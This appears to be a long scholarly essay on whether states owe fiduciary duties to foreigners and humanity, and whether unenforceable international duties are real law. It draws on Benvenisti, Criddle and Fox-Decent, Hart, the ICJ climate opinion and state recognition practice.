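On Benvenisti's account, Upland's ministry must find out what each schedule would do to the farmers and hear them before it decides. If the two schedules cost Upland the same, it must choose the one that spares the crops. If the slower schedule is more expensive, Upland may choose the faster one after weighing the harm honestly, unless the result would be something like a famine. It owes the farmers this even if Lowland has never consulted anyone in Upland. It has no right to reorganise Lowland's farms, however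 much water they waste.

Existing law is stricter than Benvenisti's minimum in one respect. The ICJ has held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. This is a duty of due diligence, so the state must do what it reasonably can but does not have to guarantee success. The duty includes assessing risks and, where appropriate, notifying and consulting other states. Upland could therefore break the law by choosing the faster schedule even if it had met Benvenisti's minimum. But Benvenisti goes further than the law by letting Lowland's farmers speak for themselves, whereas the law requires Upland to consult their government. This difference matters if their government does not care about them.

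The duty to accommodate foreigners when this requires no sacrifice is the weakest of the three, because almost every accommodation requires some. The duty to weigh their interests is easy to satisfy on paper, since a ministry can record that it considered the farmers and then ignore them. The duty to give them a voice is more useful when no judge is available, because outsiders can see whether Upland published its plans and held a hearing.

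CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, an account of the research project Benvenisti led on this theory, concludes that states already have legal duties toward outsiders. It cites the general doctrine on abuse of rights and the rights of passage through straits or across another state's land. The conclusion is convincing for rivers and straits, but much less so for, say, a change in interest rates that puts people abroad out of work.

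### McCrudden's doubts

In *AJIL Symposium*, the human rights lawyer Christopher McCrudden tested Benvenisti's theory on Britain's dispute with the European Court of Human Rights over votes for prisoners. The House of Commons was defying the court, and senior ministers were talking about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments with much worse records could use Britain's example as an excuse. McCrudden sympathises with the idea that states have moral duties beyond their borders, but he does not think Benvenisti gives a sceptic any new reason to accept that Britain should consider this effect.

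McCrudden's main complaint is that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal worth, although the explanation would affect what states owe foreigners. Equal worth might require only that a state not violate foreigners' human rights, which is far less than weighing their interests in every decision. McCrudden also finds no historical evidence that humanity ever allocated territory to states. He denies that the duties are minimal, since they would apply to any decision that might harm anyone abroad, and Haiti would owe them to Americans just as the United States would owe them to Haitians. He also suspects paternalism in Benvenisti's question about whether old-fashioned sovereignty is still in the best interest of weak states.

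Benvenisti returned to the last point in 2015, though he was answering other critics. He quoted C. S. Lewis's warning that a tyranny sincerely exercised for the good of its victims may be the most oppressive kind. He argued that taxing the rich to benefit the poor, or imposing human rights from outside, still treats poor people as objects, when what they lack is an effective voice. This is a good answer for Lowland's farmers, who would get a hearing rather than a guardian, but it does not help Haiti's officials, who would have to find time to hear from Americans.

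The historical objection is weaker than McCrudden suggests. A state that keeps people off a piece of land can owe them a justification today even if nobody ever granted it the land. His objection about equal worth is stronger, because showing that foreigners matter equally does not show that a government must weigh all their interests.

McCrudden would prefer to base duties to outsiders on self-interest, promises or membership of a common community. These grounds work well for Britain, which signed the Convention and benefits from having stable neighbours, but not for the dam. Upland has promised nothing and has little to fear from Lowland, and the two share a community only if it is humanity as a whole, which is nearly Benvenisti's view. Duties to people too weak to bargain therefore need Benvenisti's more ambitious argument.

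### A person with nowhere to be

Refugees are often in that position. After Myanmar's army attacked Rohingya villages in August 2017, more than 742,000 people fled to Bangladesh, where almost a million Rohingya now live in camps.

Criddle and Fox-Decent derive a duty to people outside a state's borders from the system of borders. International law divides the land among states and lets each of them keep outsiders out. If a woman's own state drives her away and every other state refuses her, she has no right to be anywhere, so she trespasses simply by existing. This result comes from the way all states together divide the earth, not from any single state. They can claim to divide it on everyone's behalf only if the arrangement guarantees each person a reasonable chance of a decent life somewhere. States are therefore joint stewards of the earth's surface, and each may exclude outsiders only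 if it helps provide refuge for exiles.

Benvenisti's theory gives an asylum seeker a right to have the state consider her situation and at least justify turning her away. Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory gives her a right to a safe place. This right is stronger but covers fewer people. Their theory explains well why she must be able to live somewhere, but it does not determine where.

Refugee law has the same gap. The Refugee Convention forbids a state to return refugees to a place where their life or freedom would be in danger. It does not expressly give them a right to asylum or forbid governments to stop their boats at sea, and it does not cover people who flee natural disasters or climate change. Bangladesh may not push the Rohingya back into Myanmar, but a distant rich country breaks no clear rule if it takes none of them. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that it owes a fair share of the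 effort. They point to the New York Declaration of 2016, in which all 193 members of the United Nations endorsed the principle of sharing the burden. But they admit that the case for a legal obligation is still largely aspirational.

### No state may judge its own cause

If each state decides for itself what its fair share is, it is judging its own case. Criddle and Fox-Decent's 2026 book, *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law*, starts from the old maxim that nobody may be both judge and party in the same case. It applies the maxim to states because they are sovereign equals. A state may act alone where it has exclusive authority, but where another state also has rights or authority, a unilateral decision would treat that state as a subordinate. The only way to avoid this is to settle the matter together.

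The book identifies four situations in which states therefore have a duty to cooperate, even without a treaty:

- Jurisdiction is unsettled, for instance because two states claim the same stretch of sea.
- Jurisdiction is concurrent, so that more than one state may regulate the same conduct.
- States hold jurisdiction jointly, as they might over a common resource.
- The rights of states conflict, for instance when a landlocked country needs a route to the sea through its neighbour.

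The duty has the same content in all four. Substantively, states must try to resolve the matter on equitable principles, with due regard for each other's rights and authority, but the duty does not dictate any particular outcome. Procedurally, they must investigate, consult and negotiate in good faith. If negotiations fail, they must turn to mediation, arbitration, a court or some other third party.

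Under these rules Upland could not decide alone how to divide the river, even after giving the farmers a fair hearing. It would have to negotiate with Lowland and, if the talks failed, let someone else help settle the dispute. This is a tighter constraint than Benvenisti's, which lets Upland make the final decision. But the negotiations are between governments, and a Lowland government that did not care about its farmers could bargain their water away.

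Criddle and Fox-Decent present this as the best explanation of rules that states already accept on rivers, oceans, pollution and disputed territory. The evidence is good for those subjects but weaker for refugees and international cartels, where they argue for something most states do not yet recognise. The hardest part is the requirement to go to a third party, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent. A state can therefore negotiate for years and then refuse to let anyone judge the result. Criddle and Fox-Decent call the development gradual and partial, and they list recent setbacks, including the United States' departure from the World Health Organization and its rejection of the Paris Agreement on climate change.

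### The climate opinion

Climate change is the largest case of harm across borders, and the ICJ has now considered it. In 2019, 27 students at the University of the South Pacific asked governments in the region to seek the Court's opinion on what states must do about it. Vanuatu took up the idea, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly referred the question to the Court with no votes against. According to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), 96 states and 11 international organisations spoke at the hearings. The United States and other large emitters argued that only the climate treaties applied, and that these let each state choose its own emissions cuts.

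On 23 July 2025 the judges unanimously rejected this. They held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate as well as direct damage to a neighbour, and that the standard of diligence is stringent. They also held that states must cooperate, because uncoordinated efforts may achieve nothing meaningful. Both duties belong to customary law, so they bind states outside the Paris Agreement too. Subsidising fossil fuels could breach a state's obligations. As ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* explains, a state in breach must stop, guarantee that it will not do so again, and make full reparation to the states it has injured.

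In paragraph 156 of the text published by the United Nations, the Court traces fairness between generations to the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity", who must keep living conditions dignified and pass them on to later generations. The Court adds in the next paragraph that this fairness helps judges and governments interpret existing rules but does not displace those rules or go beyond them. The trustees in this passage are people alive today rather than states, and the beneficiaries are future people rather than foreigners alive now.

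Jannika Jahn and Nele Suchantke argue in Völkerrechtsblog's *From Carbon Sovereignty to Trusteeship of the Climate Commons* (2025) that the Court extended the idea from generations to states. They have some support, since the Court told states to consider the interests of future generations when making policy. Benvenisti's *Trustees of Humanity* (2026) finds a "striking convergence" between the Court's view and his own theory. He argues that the Court rejected a purely domestic view of what a sovereign is responsible for and required states to consider others. He adds that trusteeship can answer when states' duties over their emissions began, which the Court left open. A great deal of money could depend on that date, because the earlier the duty began, the more past emissions may count as breaches.

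The Court's opinion agrees with the theory that states are trustees mostly in its results. The Court reached them through customary rules on environmental harm and cooperation, and it could have deleted the words about trustees without changing any of its main conclusions. The opinion is therefore good evidence that states have legal duties toward people elsewhere, but weak evidence that these duties come from trusteeship. Its emphasis on cooperation fits Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory at least as well as Benvenisti's.

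An advisory opinion does not require the consent of the states concerned. The General Assembly asked the question, so there was no defendant, and no emitter could block the case by refusing to appear. The opinion is not binding, however. The Court made no finding against any individual state, and the General Assembly may choose whether to give effect to the opinion. But the treaties and customary rules that the Court interpreted do bind states, and another court may read them the same way in a binding judgment. *Law as Provocation* (2026), a critique from the realist school of international relations, correctly argues that the opinion cannot compel states to comply. Binding judgments can also fail to do so, as when the Court's judgment for Nicaragua did not stop the United States.

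On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly backed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to allAfrica (2026). The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran were among those voting against. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that the United States had campaigned to make Vanuatu withdraw the resolution. It also reports that some courts already cite the opinion, including one that found the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire. But Bonaire is a Dutch island, so that ruling concerned a state's duty to its own people and does not show that a court will order a state to protect foreigners. In November, according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026), Vanuatu was still pressing for the opinion to guide that year's climate negotiations.

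### Two sets of beneficiaries

A solicitor who acts for both the buyer and the seller of a house cannot get a better price for one without harming the other. A state that is a trustee for both its own people and humanity seems to have the same problem. A trustee can be fair to three sisters because they all expect even-handed treatment, but citizens expect their government to favour them over outsiders.

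Much of this conflict is only apparent. A trustee who refuses to steal a neighbour's car for the child in his care is not disloyal to her, because his duty never included stealing. Likewise, Upland does not betray its citizens by declining to ruin Lowland's harvest. There is also no conflict when a government can accommodate foreigners without any loss to its citizens. Benvenisti's minimal duties mostly avoid the conflict, though they do so by requiring very little of states.

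The conflict remains where outsiders need something expensive, such as refuge, disaster relief or deep cuts in emissions. Criddle and Fox-Decent say that a state then has two roles. As its people's representative it may bargain hard for them, but as a steward of humanity it must keep its demands reasonable. At the Glasgow climate talks in 2021, China and India refused to accept a "phase-out" of coal power but agreed to a "phasedown". Criddle and Fox-Decent think this was plausibly within a good steward's discretion. They may be right, but they give no example of a demand that would have gone too far, and the same officials have to fill both roles.

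So the two duties can coexist, but the government that has to balance them is biased. Citizens can vote it out and foreigners cannot, so foreigners will tend to get less than their share whenever it costs citizens money. Developed countries had promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020, but they missed the target. The Glasgow agreement noted the failure "with deep regret" and called on them to at least double their finance for adaptation from 2019 levels by 2025.

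Private law deals with a conflict like this by requiring the informed consent of both sides or by sending the matter to a judge. Lowland's farmers have neither protection. The best substitute is the rule that no one may judge their own case. That rule would stop Upland from deciding alone how much it owes the farmers, but Upland can still refuse to let anyone else decide.

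## Whether an unenforceable duty is still a duty

If Upland fills its reservoir in one dry season and ruins Lowland's harvest, no international court can hear the case unless Upland agrees. A sceptic might say that Upland therefore never had a duty, only a reason to feel ashamed. Thomas Hobbes's argument about who can cancel a duty supports this view, as does John Austin's about what happens to someone who breaks one.

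### The sceptic's case

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of his own state. He can repeal any law that troubles him, and a person who can be free of a law whenever he wants is already free of it. A promise to oneself has the same defect, since a man who promises himself to give up sugar can release himself from the promise whenever he wants. Hobbes's sovereign also owes his subjects nothing by contract, because they made their agreement with one another, not with him.

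Troper's remark that self-limitations are not real limits applies the same reasoning to constitutions. Benvenisti illustrates it with Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The ropes held because the sailors refused to untie him, but a state that binds itself has nobody else to keep it bound. A parliament that bans detention without trial can repeal the ban whenever it wants to detain somebody.

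Austin, an English jurist, reached a similar result by defining law as a sovereign's command. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he defined a command as a wish backed by a threat of harm, which he called a sanction. A person has a legal duty if he is liable to that harm for disobeying. The sovereign is whoever most of a society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody else. Nobody can command the sovereign, so the sovereign has no legal duties. Austin classed international law with the rules of honour and fashion, as "positive morality".

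Together these arguments make it very hard for a fiduciary theorist to show that a state is bound by any duty. A state can lift whatever limits it has put on itself, and it can ignore limits that others announce but cannot enforce. If it keeps to a limit anyway, the sceptic can say that it did so only because it wanted to.

Both men thought that rulers could do wrong. Hobbes held that the law of nature binds a sovereign, who must account for his conduct only to God. Austin accepted that nations have duties of a kind, which they observe for fear of provoking general hostility. But the fiduciary theory asserts that a sovereign has a *legal* duty that people under its power could hold it to, and both men denied this.

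### Who can dismiss the trustee

John Locke answered this kind of argument by denying that a government is the highest authority. In the *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), he called the legislature's power "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". The people keep a supreme power to remove or change a legislature that acts against its trust. The legislature can repeal its own statutes but not the terms on which it holds office, because it did not make those terms.

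Someone must still decide whether the legislature has broken its trust. Locke gave that decision to the people, reasoning that whoever appoints a deputy may judge whether the deputy has done his job. If the ruler rejects their judgment, no judge on earth can settle the matter, and the people may "appeal to Heaven", which in practice means taking up arms. Locke expected this to be rare because he thought people would put up with a good deal of mismanagement and rise only after a long series of abuses.

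This is a good answer to Hobbes as far as governments are concerned, since a ruler whom the people can dismiss is not bound only to himself. The eight-year-old with the dishonest uncle has no such power. But revolution is a crude remedy, and it does little for a small minority whose mistreatment the majority does not mind. (How citizens manage to restrain a ruler short of revolution is a later subject.)

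Hobbes's argument also applies to a supreme people, who can release themselves from a duty just as a sovereign can. Locke's trust therefore binds a government to its people but does not bind the people to anyone else. Upland's voters may be delighted with the dam, but Lowland's farmers did not appoint Upland's government and cannot dismiss it.

### A claim to authority

Troper and Dyzenhaus avoid this problem by not relying on consent. Troper's evidence comes from monarchies. In 1610 King James told his subjects that monarchy was "the supremest thing upon earth". That same year the judge Edward Coke held that the King could not change the common law without Parliament, and that the common law controlled even Parliament. In France, high courts called *parlements* claimed a right to refuse to register royal laws that conflicted with the fundamental laws of the realm.

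These judges could not compel the king. James eventually dismissed Coke, and a French king could force a law through by attending the *parlement* in person. Without claiming to outrank the king, the judges spoke in the name of the people or the common law, and a king who wanted to rule by right rather than force could not easily disown either.

Dyzenhaus finds a general version of this idea in Hermann Heller, a German jurist of the Weimar period. On his reading of Heller, fundamental legal principles are part of what makes an organisation a state, so a sovereign cannot stand outside them. A tax collector and a robber may take the same sum from the same person, but the tax collector also claims that the person *ought* to pay. Dyzenhaus argues that anyone who makes such a claim becomes bound by the requirements of the rule of law. He calls this a principle of humanity because it applies to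 any exercise of sovereign power that affects a person's important interests.

If this is right, a sovereign, like the junta that claims a right to obedience, cannot ignore legal limits and keep the authority it claims. The sovereign did not create these limits and cannot repeal them, which answers Troper's objection and makes Ulysses, who ordered his own restraint, the wrong comparison.

The argument works best for people whom the state commands. Dyzenhaus says that a state that exercises sovereign power over someone's interests already claims authority over that person, but this is doubtful for Lowland's farmers. Upland takes the water without giving them orders or asking them to obey. Benvenisti accepts that arguments that start from a state's relationship with its own people are harder to extend to outsiders. Lowland needs rules that hold between states, and Austin's challenge is most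 serious for those rules.

### Duties without sanctions

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, gave the best-known answer to Austin in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A gunman who tells a bank clerk to hand over the money is expressing a wish and backing it with a threat. The clerk may have no choice, but he has no duty to hand it over. A man who cheats on his taxes and escapes to a country that will never send him back did have a duty to pay, even though he was never going to be punished. A credible threat is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a duty.

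Hart thought that a duty depends instead on a rule that a group treats as a common standard. Its members criticise people who break the rule, demand that they keep it, and regard both the criticism and the demands as justified. On this account the group must generally accept the rule, but not everyone it covers has to, so a thief who rejects property law is still bound by it.

Hart explained why law between states can exist without a central police force. People are roughly equal in strength, and even the strongest man has to sleep, so a law-abiding majority can usually overpower a few criminals, and must do so to stop them from exploiting everyone else. States are very unequal, and a war against a strong one could do more damage than the original breach. Organised force is therefore less reliable between states, and threatening it may add little to the deterrent that the risks of war already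 provide.

Yet states make claims under international rules, demand compensation for breaches, and cite breaches to justify retaliation. Hart observed that when states break a rule, they usually try to hide the facts rather than deny that the rule binds them. A familiar example is a government that tortures in secret and denies it in public.

Hart also rejected the view that a state can be bound only by limits it imposes on itself. A new state is subject to the general rules from the start, and a state that acquires a coastline becomes subject to the rules of the sea without anyone asking for its consent. Even a treaty depends on the rule that agreements bind, which the parties did not create by signing it. Hobbes's argument therefore applies only to duties owed to oneself. A man can release himself from a promise to himself, but only his neighbour can release him from a promise to pay the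 neighbour ten pounds.

Hart admitted that international law, with no legislature and no courts with compulsory jurisdiction, resembles the customs of a simple society more than a modern legal system. Still, he was right that an unenforced duty can be a duty. Austin's theory cannot explain why a tax cheat who escapes punishment still had a duty to pay. But Hart's account makes a legal duty depend on what states generally accept, so it gives the fiduciary theorist strong support for the ban on torture and much weaker support for a general duty to act as a trustee of humanity.

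### Who enforces a constitution?

In *Law for States* (2009), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Daryl Levinson pointed out that three criticisms of international law also apply to constitutional law. Critics say that international law is uncertain, that nobody can enforce it against the powerful, and that sovereigns cannot really be subject to it. But people also disagree about what a constitution means, the police are part of the government it is supposed to restrain, and the people bound by it are supposedly sovereign.

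The United States government has obeyed some court rulings that judges had no means to enforce and defied others. In April 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he gave them back the same day, although the Court had no troops to send. In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the army to bring before him a Maryland man it was holding without trial. The officer in charge refused. Taney wrote that a force too strong for him to overcome had resisted his power, and he left President Lincoln to decide what to do.

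Whatever they think of Taney's ruling, few lawyers would say that the Constitution bound Truman, who obeyed the Supreme Court, but not Lincoln, who disregarded Taney. So anyone who thinks that a constitution is real law cannot dismiss international law merely because no one stands above states to enforce it.

A consistent sceptic can accept Goldsmith and Levinson's comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. Austin took this position long before them, holding that constitutional rules are only positive morality as far as the sovereign is concerned. Goldsmith and Levinson therefore persuade only people who already accept constitutional law as law, though that includes nearly everyone who works with it.

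The comparison also does not show that international law works equally well. Congress, the press and voters could have punished Truman politically for defying the Court, and many of his own officials would have hesitated to help him do it. Upland has a legislature, press, voters and officials too, but they may side with Upland. The comparison does not show whom a state must serve either, since a constitution could just as well bind a government to serve a king.

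### Must a loyal state mean it?

Even if a duty can exist without an enforcer, it might not be a *fiduciary* duty. *Fiduciary Political Theory* (Leib and Galoob, 2016) argues that fiduciary norms demand three things that international law does not.

Leib and Galoob start with deliberation. They imagine a surgeon who has botched a certain operation every time she has tried it. She does it again, guesses which tendon to cut, and guesses right. They argue that if she is a fiduciary, she has failed her patient even if he is unharmed, because she was careless. If she had instead written in her notebook a firm plan to injure him, she would have betrayed him before picking up a knife, although a criminal court would probably call this mere preparation.

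A fiduciary must also act for the right reasons. Someone who looks after a beneficiary's money only because the two share a religion is loyal to the religion, and the beneficiary just happens to gain.

Finally, the duty is "robust", a term Leib and Galoob take from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A friend who would abandon you in bad times is not a true friend, even if bad times never come. Likewise, a loyal fiduciary must watch for changes in the beneficiary's interests and be ready to respond to them. Leib and Galoob give the example of a malaria researcher who fails to do this. She could easily check a patient's sample for a second parasite but avoids looking because, if she found it, she would have to treat it.

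According to Leib and Galoob, international law requires none of this except some flexibility as people's needs change. In their main example, State A refuses to extradite anyone to State B solely to please State C, not knowing that State B tortures prisoners. State A has protected people from torture for a bad reason, but it has broken no rule of human rights law. Leib and Galoob think this is sensible because preventing torture matters most, a state's motives are very hard to discover, and policing those motives would intrude deeply into its affairs. They add that activists often shame governments into behaving better. If conduct that came from shame did not count as compliance, the activists would be confused about what they were achieving. Leib and Galoob concede that the mismatch is empirical, not conceptual, so a different international order could include these requirements.

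Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that Leib and Galoob have described friendship rather than fiduciary law, since good faith is no defence to breaking the no-conflict and no-profit rules. Galoob and Leib had anticipated this objection with the example of a hedge fund whose managers let software choose the investments. Even if the managers took no secret profit and had no conflict of interest, Galoob and Leib thought they would be disloyal, because the investors' interests played no part in their thinking. They also thought a court could make the managers give up their commissions. Criddle and Fox-Decent know of no real case like this, although algorithmic trading is common, and conclude that the example reflects Galoob and Leib's idea of loyalty rather than the law's. That seems right as long as the managers chose the software carefully and keep checking that it suits their investors. If they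 did neither, they have broken the duty of care, and a court can establish that without asking what they felt.

The extradition example is also weaker than it looks. The Torture Convention forbids a state to send someone where there are substantial grounds for believing he would be in danger of torture. State A had no such grounds, so it had no duty to refuse, and its reasons for refusing were irrelevant. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that where there are grounds for concern, courts do examine how the state reached its decision. In *Suresh v. Canada* (2002), the Canadian Supreme Court ruled for a man facing deportation, because the government had not properly disclosed its case against him. In *Agiza v. Sweden* (2005), a United Nations committee focused on the risk at the time of removal, so a state can breach the Convention even if nobody tortures the person after he arrives.

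In most other human rights cases, a court asks first whether the state has limited a right, and then whether the state can justify the limit as a proportionate means to a public end. The second stage tests only the reasoning the state is prepared to defend in public. Peremptory norms work more like the no-profit rule, because no justification for genocide could succeed and the court does not need to hear one.

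Criddle and Fox-Decent's most fundamental objection is still that no court can force a person to be inwardly loyal. They base it on Kant's distinction between law, which governs people's outward conduct toward one another, and ethics, which also concerns their motives. In *The Domains of Loyalty*, DeMott (2021) asks whether a legal duty of loyalty strengthens a person's own wish to be loyal or crowds it out.

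This objection succeeds against Leib and Galoob, but it could also undermine the theory it defends. Criddle and Fox-Decent say that legal obligations can be enforced by coercion, but most of a state's obligations cannot be. They need to mean that a legal duty is of a kind that an outsider could enforce without knowing what anyone thinks or feels. The ban on torture would then be a legal duty even when no one is strong enough to enforce it, whereas a duty to love one's citizens never could be.

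So Criddle and Fox-Decent have the better account of the law, but Leib and Galoob are right that a fiduciary's motives matter, and they matter more when there is no court. The uncle who handles the girl's money honestly only because he fears a judge will become dishonest when the judge leaves, but an uncle who cares about her will not. *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* (Galoob and Leib 2018) describes one purpose of fiduciary duties as preventing betrayal or, failing that, having it put right as far as possible. When nobody can put a betrayal right, only prevention is left, and it depends largely on the fiduciary's motives.

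### Explaining a bombing campaign

Leib and Galoob also wrote that international law lacks a rigorous "culture of justification", in which those with power must give reasons for how they use it. In *Explaining International Acts*, Keitner (2018) disagrees and tests the claim against the use of force, where states might seem least likely to explain themselves. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force in another state's territory without its consent only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A state that uses force outside these exceptions can give a legal reason, give a policy reason, or say nothing.

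When NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the UN Security Council's authorisation, Britain argued that "overwhelming humanitarian necessity" made the campaign lawful. The United States supported the campaign but cited a unique combination of circumstances instead of announcing a new doctrine, because it did not want to weaken the rules on the use of force for the future. Vladimir Putin still cited the "Kosovo precedent" in 2014 to justify annexing Crimea, though many observers rejected the comparison.

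In August 2013, after a chemical attack in Syria, Britain published three conditions for humanitarian intervention. There must be convincing evidence of extreme distress, there must be no practicable alternative to force, and the force used must be limited to what relief requires. Goldsmith complained that the document contained no legal analysis, but he thought a poor legal justification was better than none, because offering none can look like indifference to the law.

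In April 2017 the United States struck a Syrian airfield without giving a clear legal justification. A senator demanded one, and an advocacy group sued to obtain one. The international lawyer Monica Hakimi had advised against offering a legal argument, because any available would be a stretch and other states could use it later. A year later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets together. Britain again claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, France appealed to the Charter's "goals and values", and the American defence secretary said the allies had done what they believed was right under international law. Many experts rejected the British argument, but other states did not broadly condemn the strikes.

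Fox-Decent and Criddle go too far in taking Keitner's cases to show that states felt compelled to explain themselves, because the United States stayed silent in 2017. Keitner says that other considerations seem to have outweighed the pressure to explain. Treating that silence as an indirect sign of respect for the law would also be a mistake, because if a state respects a rule whether it speaks or stays silent, we have no way to tell when it doesn't.

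The evidence does support Hart's more modest claim. Governments use these rules as standards and expect others to hold them to the reasons they give. American officials would not have worried about setting a precedent in Kosovo if legal arguments had no consequences. But in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued that governments often use legal language to rationalise what they wanted to do anyway, and the strikes of 1999, 2017 and 2018, which all went ahead, fit that description too. Evidence that the need to justify an attack restrains states would have to come from cases where a government dropped a plan because it could not find a decent argument. Such cases are hard to find because they leave little public trace.

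### When loyalty is expensive

Even a duty that courts can enforce may not change what people do. In *The Fiduciary Game*, Roth (2024) uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will do, to argue that fiduciary duties cannot sufficiently restrain self-interested people. In her summary of the article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Fiduciary Duties Fail to Bridge the Public-Private Law Gap*, she specifies that duties to set aside one's own interest do not work in the long run without targeted regulation and enforcement.

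In her first game, company directors decide how much to pay an executive. They owe shareholders a duty not to overpay, but they need the executive's approval to keep their well-paid seats, and the executive can put social pressure on them. Roth assumes that keeping the seat is worth more to a director than the wish to serve shareholders and the risk of a lawsuit put together. A director therefore overpays whenever

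*J* > *m* + *pL*,

where *J* is the value of keeping the seat, *m* is how much he values serving the shareholders, *p* is the chance of losing a lawsuit, and *L* is what losing would cost him. Suppose that the seat is worth $300,000 and that he has a one-in-ten chance of losing $500,000 in court. The expected cost of the lawsuit is only $50,000, so he will stay honest only if honesty is worth at least $250,000 to him.

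The second game is about American employers' health plans. The administrator that decides claims keeps more money if it rejects more of them. Courts overturn its decisions only if they are arbitrary, and patients cannot easily sue as a group because each claim depends on its own facts. The employer could hire another administrator, but the employer shares the savings and owes its workers no fiduciary duty when choosing one. Roth predicts that administrators will reject expensive claims that the plan does not clearly cover, even when doctors recommend the treatment, and that employers will not replace these administrators.

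The director game assumes much of its conclusion. If directors cared more about shareholders, or if lawsuits were more likely to succeed, the inequality would reverse. The argument therefore shows which quantities matter, not that fiduciary duties always fail. Roth's remedies act directly on those quantities. Term limits and less socialising between directors and executives would reduce the executive's influence over the directors, and review by a neutral medical expert would take the final decision on a claim away from the administrator.

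Williams (2020) takes a harsher view of leaders in general, arguing that talk of fiduciary duty does nothing to restrain a self-interested leader and harms people who believe in it, because they rely on a protection that does not exist. The warning is fair when people rely on the duty alone, but less fair when they use it as a standard, as Lowland's farmers could when they ask to see Upland's plans.

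Neither of Roth's games is about states, and the fiduciaries in both can at least be sued. Her argument doesn't address Austin's question, since a director who overpays has broken a real duty. But it makes Lowland's practical problem look worse. If Upland will not accept a court's jurisdiction, *pL* is close to zero. Whether Upland spares the harvest then depends on how much its government cares about the farmers, and on what penalties other states or its own citizens can impose if it ignores them.

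## Recognition by other states as a constraint

Other states can refuse to recognize a government, even though they cannot bring it before a judge without its consent. Recognition means accepting an entity as a state, or a regime as the government of one. New rulers nearly always want it, because other states control much of what they need. Existing states can therefore set conditions, such as fair treatment of a minority, and withhold recognition until the newcomer meets them.

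### Who recognises, and what a regime gains

Each state decides for itself whom to recognise. It can grant recognition by declaration, or by doing something that normally makes sense only between governments, such as formally exchanging ambassadors. Lower-level contact does not count, so officials can negotiate with a rebel commander over hostages without recognising him.

A seat at the United Nations comes close to settling whether a state or government is recognised, although the UN does not grant recognition. The Security Council must recommend a new member before the General Assembly can admit it, so any permanent member can keep an applicant out, as the United States did to Palestine in April 2024. When two regimes claim an existing member's seat, a nine-member Credentials Committee considers their claims and reports to the Assembly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the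 UN gives the committee minimal guidance, which is to weigh competing credentials in light of the Charter's purposes.

A recognised government can make treaties, open embassies, borrow from international lenders, claim immunity in foreign courts and draw on the state's money abroad. When the United States tried Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, on drug charges, he claimed a head of state's immunity. The American courts refused it because Washington had never recognised him as Panama's leader. In 2019 Britain recognised Juan Guaidó, an opposition leader who controlled almost nothing, as Venezuela's interim president. Nicolás Maduro still ran the country, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that British courts had to follow their government's choice. The ruling helped to keep Maduro away from nearly $2 billion of Venezuelan gold in the Bank of England.

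### Whether recognition makes a state

Most international lawyers now hold the declaratory view, which says that a state exists once it meets certain factual conditions and that recognition only acknowledges this. On the constitutive view, recognition creates the state in law.

The Montevideo Convention of 1933 sets out the usual conditions for statehood: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Green (2024), in *Three Reconstructions of 'Effectiveness'*, explains that the first three amount to effective control, meaning a government that keeps order over a more or less definite territory and the people in it. Lawyers usually add independence, which rules out colonies and puppet states. In 1920 a commission of jurists applied these conditions strictly to Finland, which had broken away from Russia and then fallen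 into civil war. The commission held that Finland had not become a state until its authorities could assert themselves throughout the country without foreign troops. The traditional test for a new government is similar, so a general who seizes power unconstitutionally becomes the government if he controls the country and depends on no foreign power.

The constitutive view, that recognition makes an entity a state, gives conflicting answers when states disagree. Kosovo would be a state for France, which recognises it, but not for Spain, which does not. Craven and Parfitt (2018), in *Statehood, Self-Determination and Recognition*, describe a related circularity in Lassa Oppenheim's 1905 treatise. Oppenheim thought that international law makes states legal persons, and that international law consists of whatever rules the civilised states consider binding. The constitutive view would also reward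 bad behaviour, since an unrecognised regime would have no legal duties toward its neighbours.

But the declaratory view can understate the importance of recognition. Craven and Parfitt give the example of Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia and has governed itself effectively for decades. No member of the United Nations recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. Somaliland may have been a state all along, but that did not get it a UN seat or a loan. So although the declaratory view better explains who has the duties of a state, the constitutive view is closer to the truth about who gets the benefits. Outsiders who want to influence a regime have to use those benefits to do it.

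### Must a government deserve it?

For Fox-Decent and Criddle, an authority has standing to govern and represent a people if it meets the fiduciary criterion. They hold that effective control still matters, because a government that controls nothing cannot protect anyone's rights, but that it is not enough. A junta that holds every town in a country but has enslaved a minority in the north cannot claim to speak for that minority, so other governments should not let it sell the north's forests or sign away its rivers.

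In ordinary practice, however, a military dictatorship gets the same sovereign status as the most participatory democracy, provided it at least nominally respects the UN Charter, as Wilson (2016) points out in *"People Power" and the Problem of Sovereignty in International Law*. Britain stopped recognising governments in 1980 and now, in most cases, recognises only states, partly because people kept mistaking recognition for approval.

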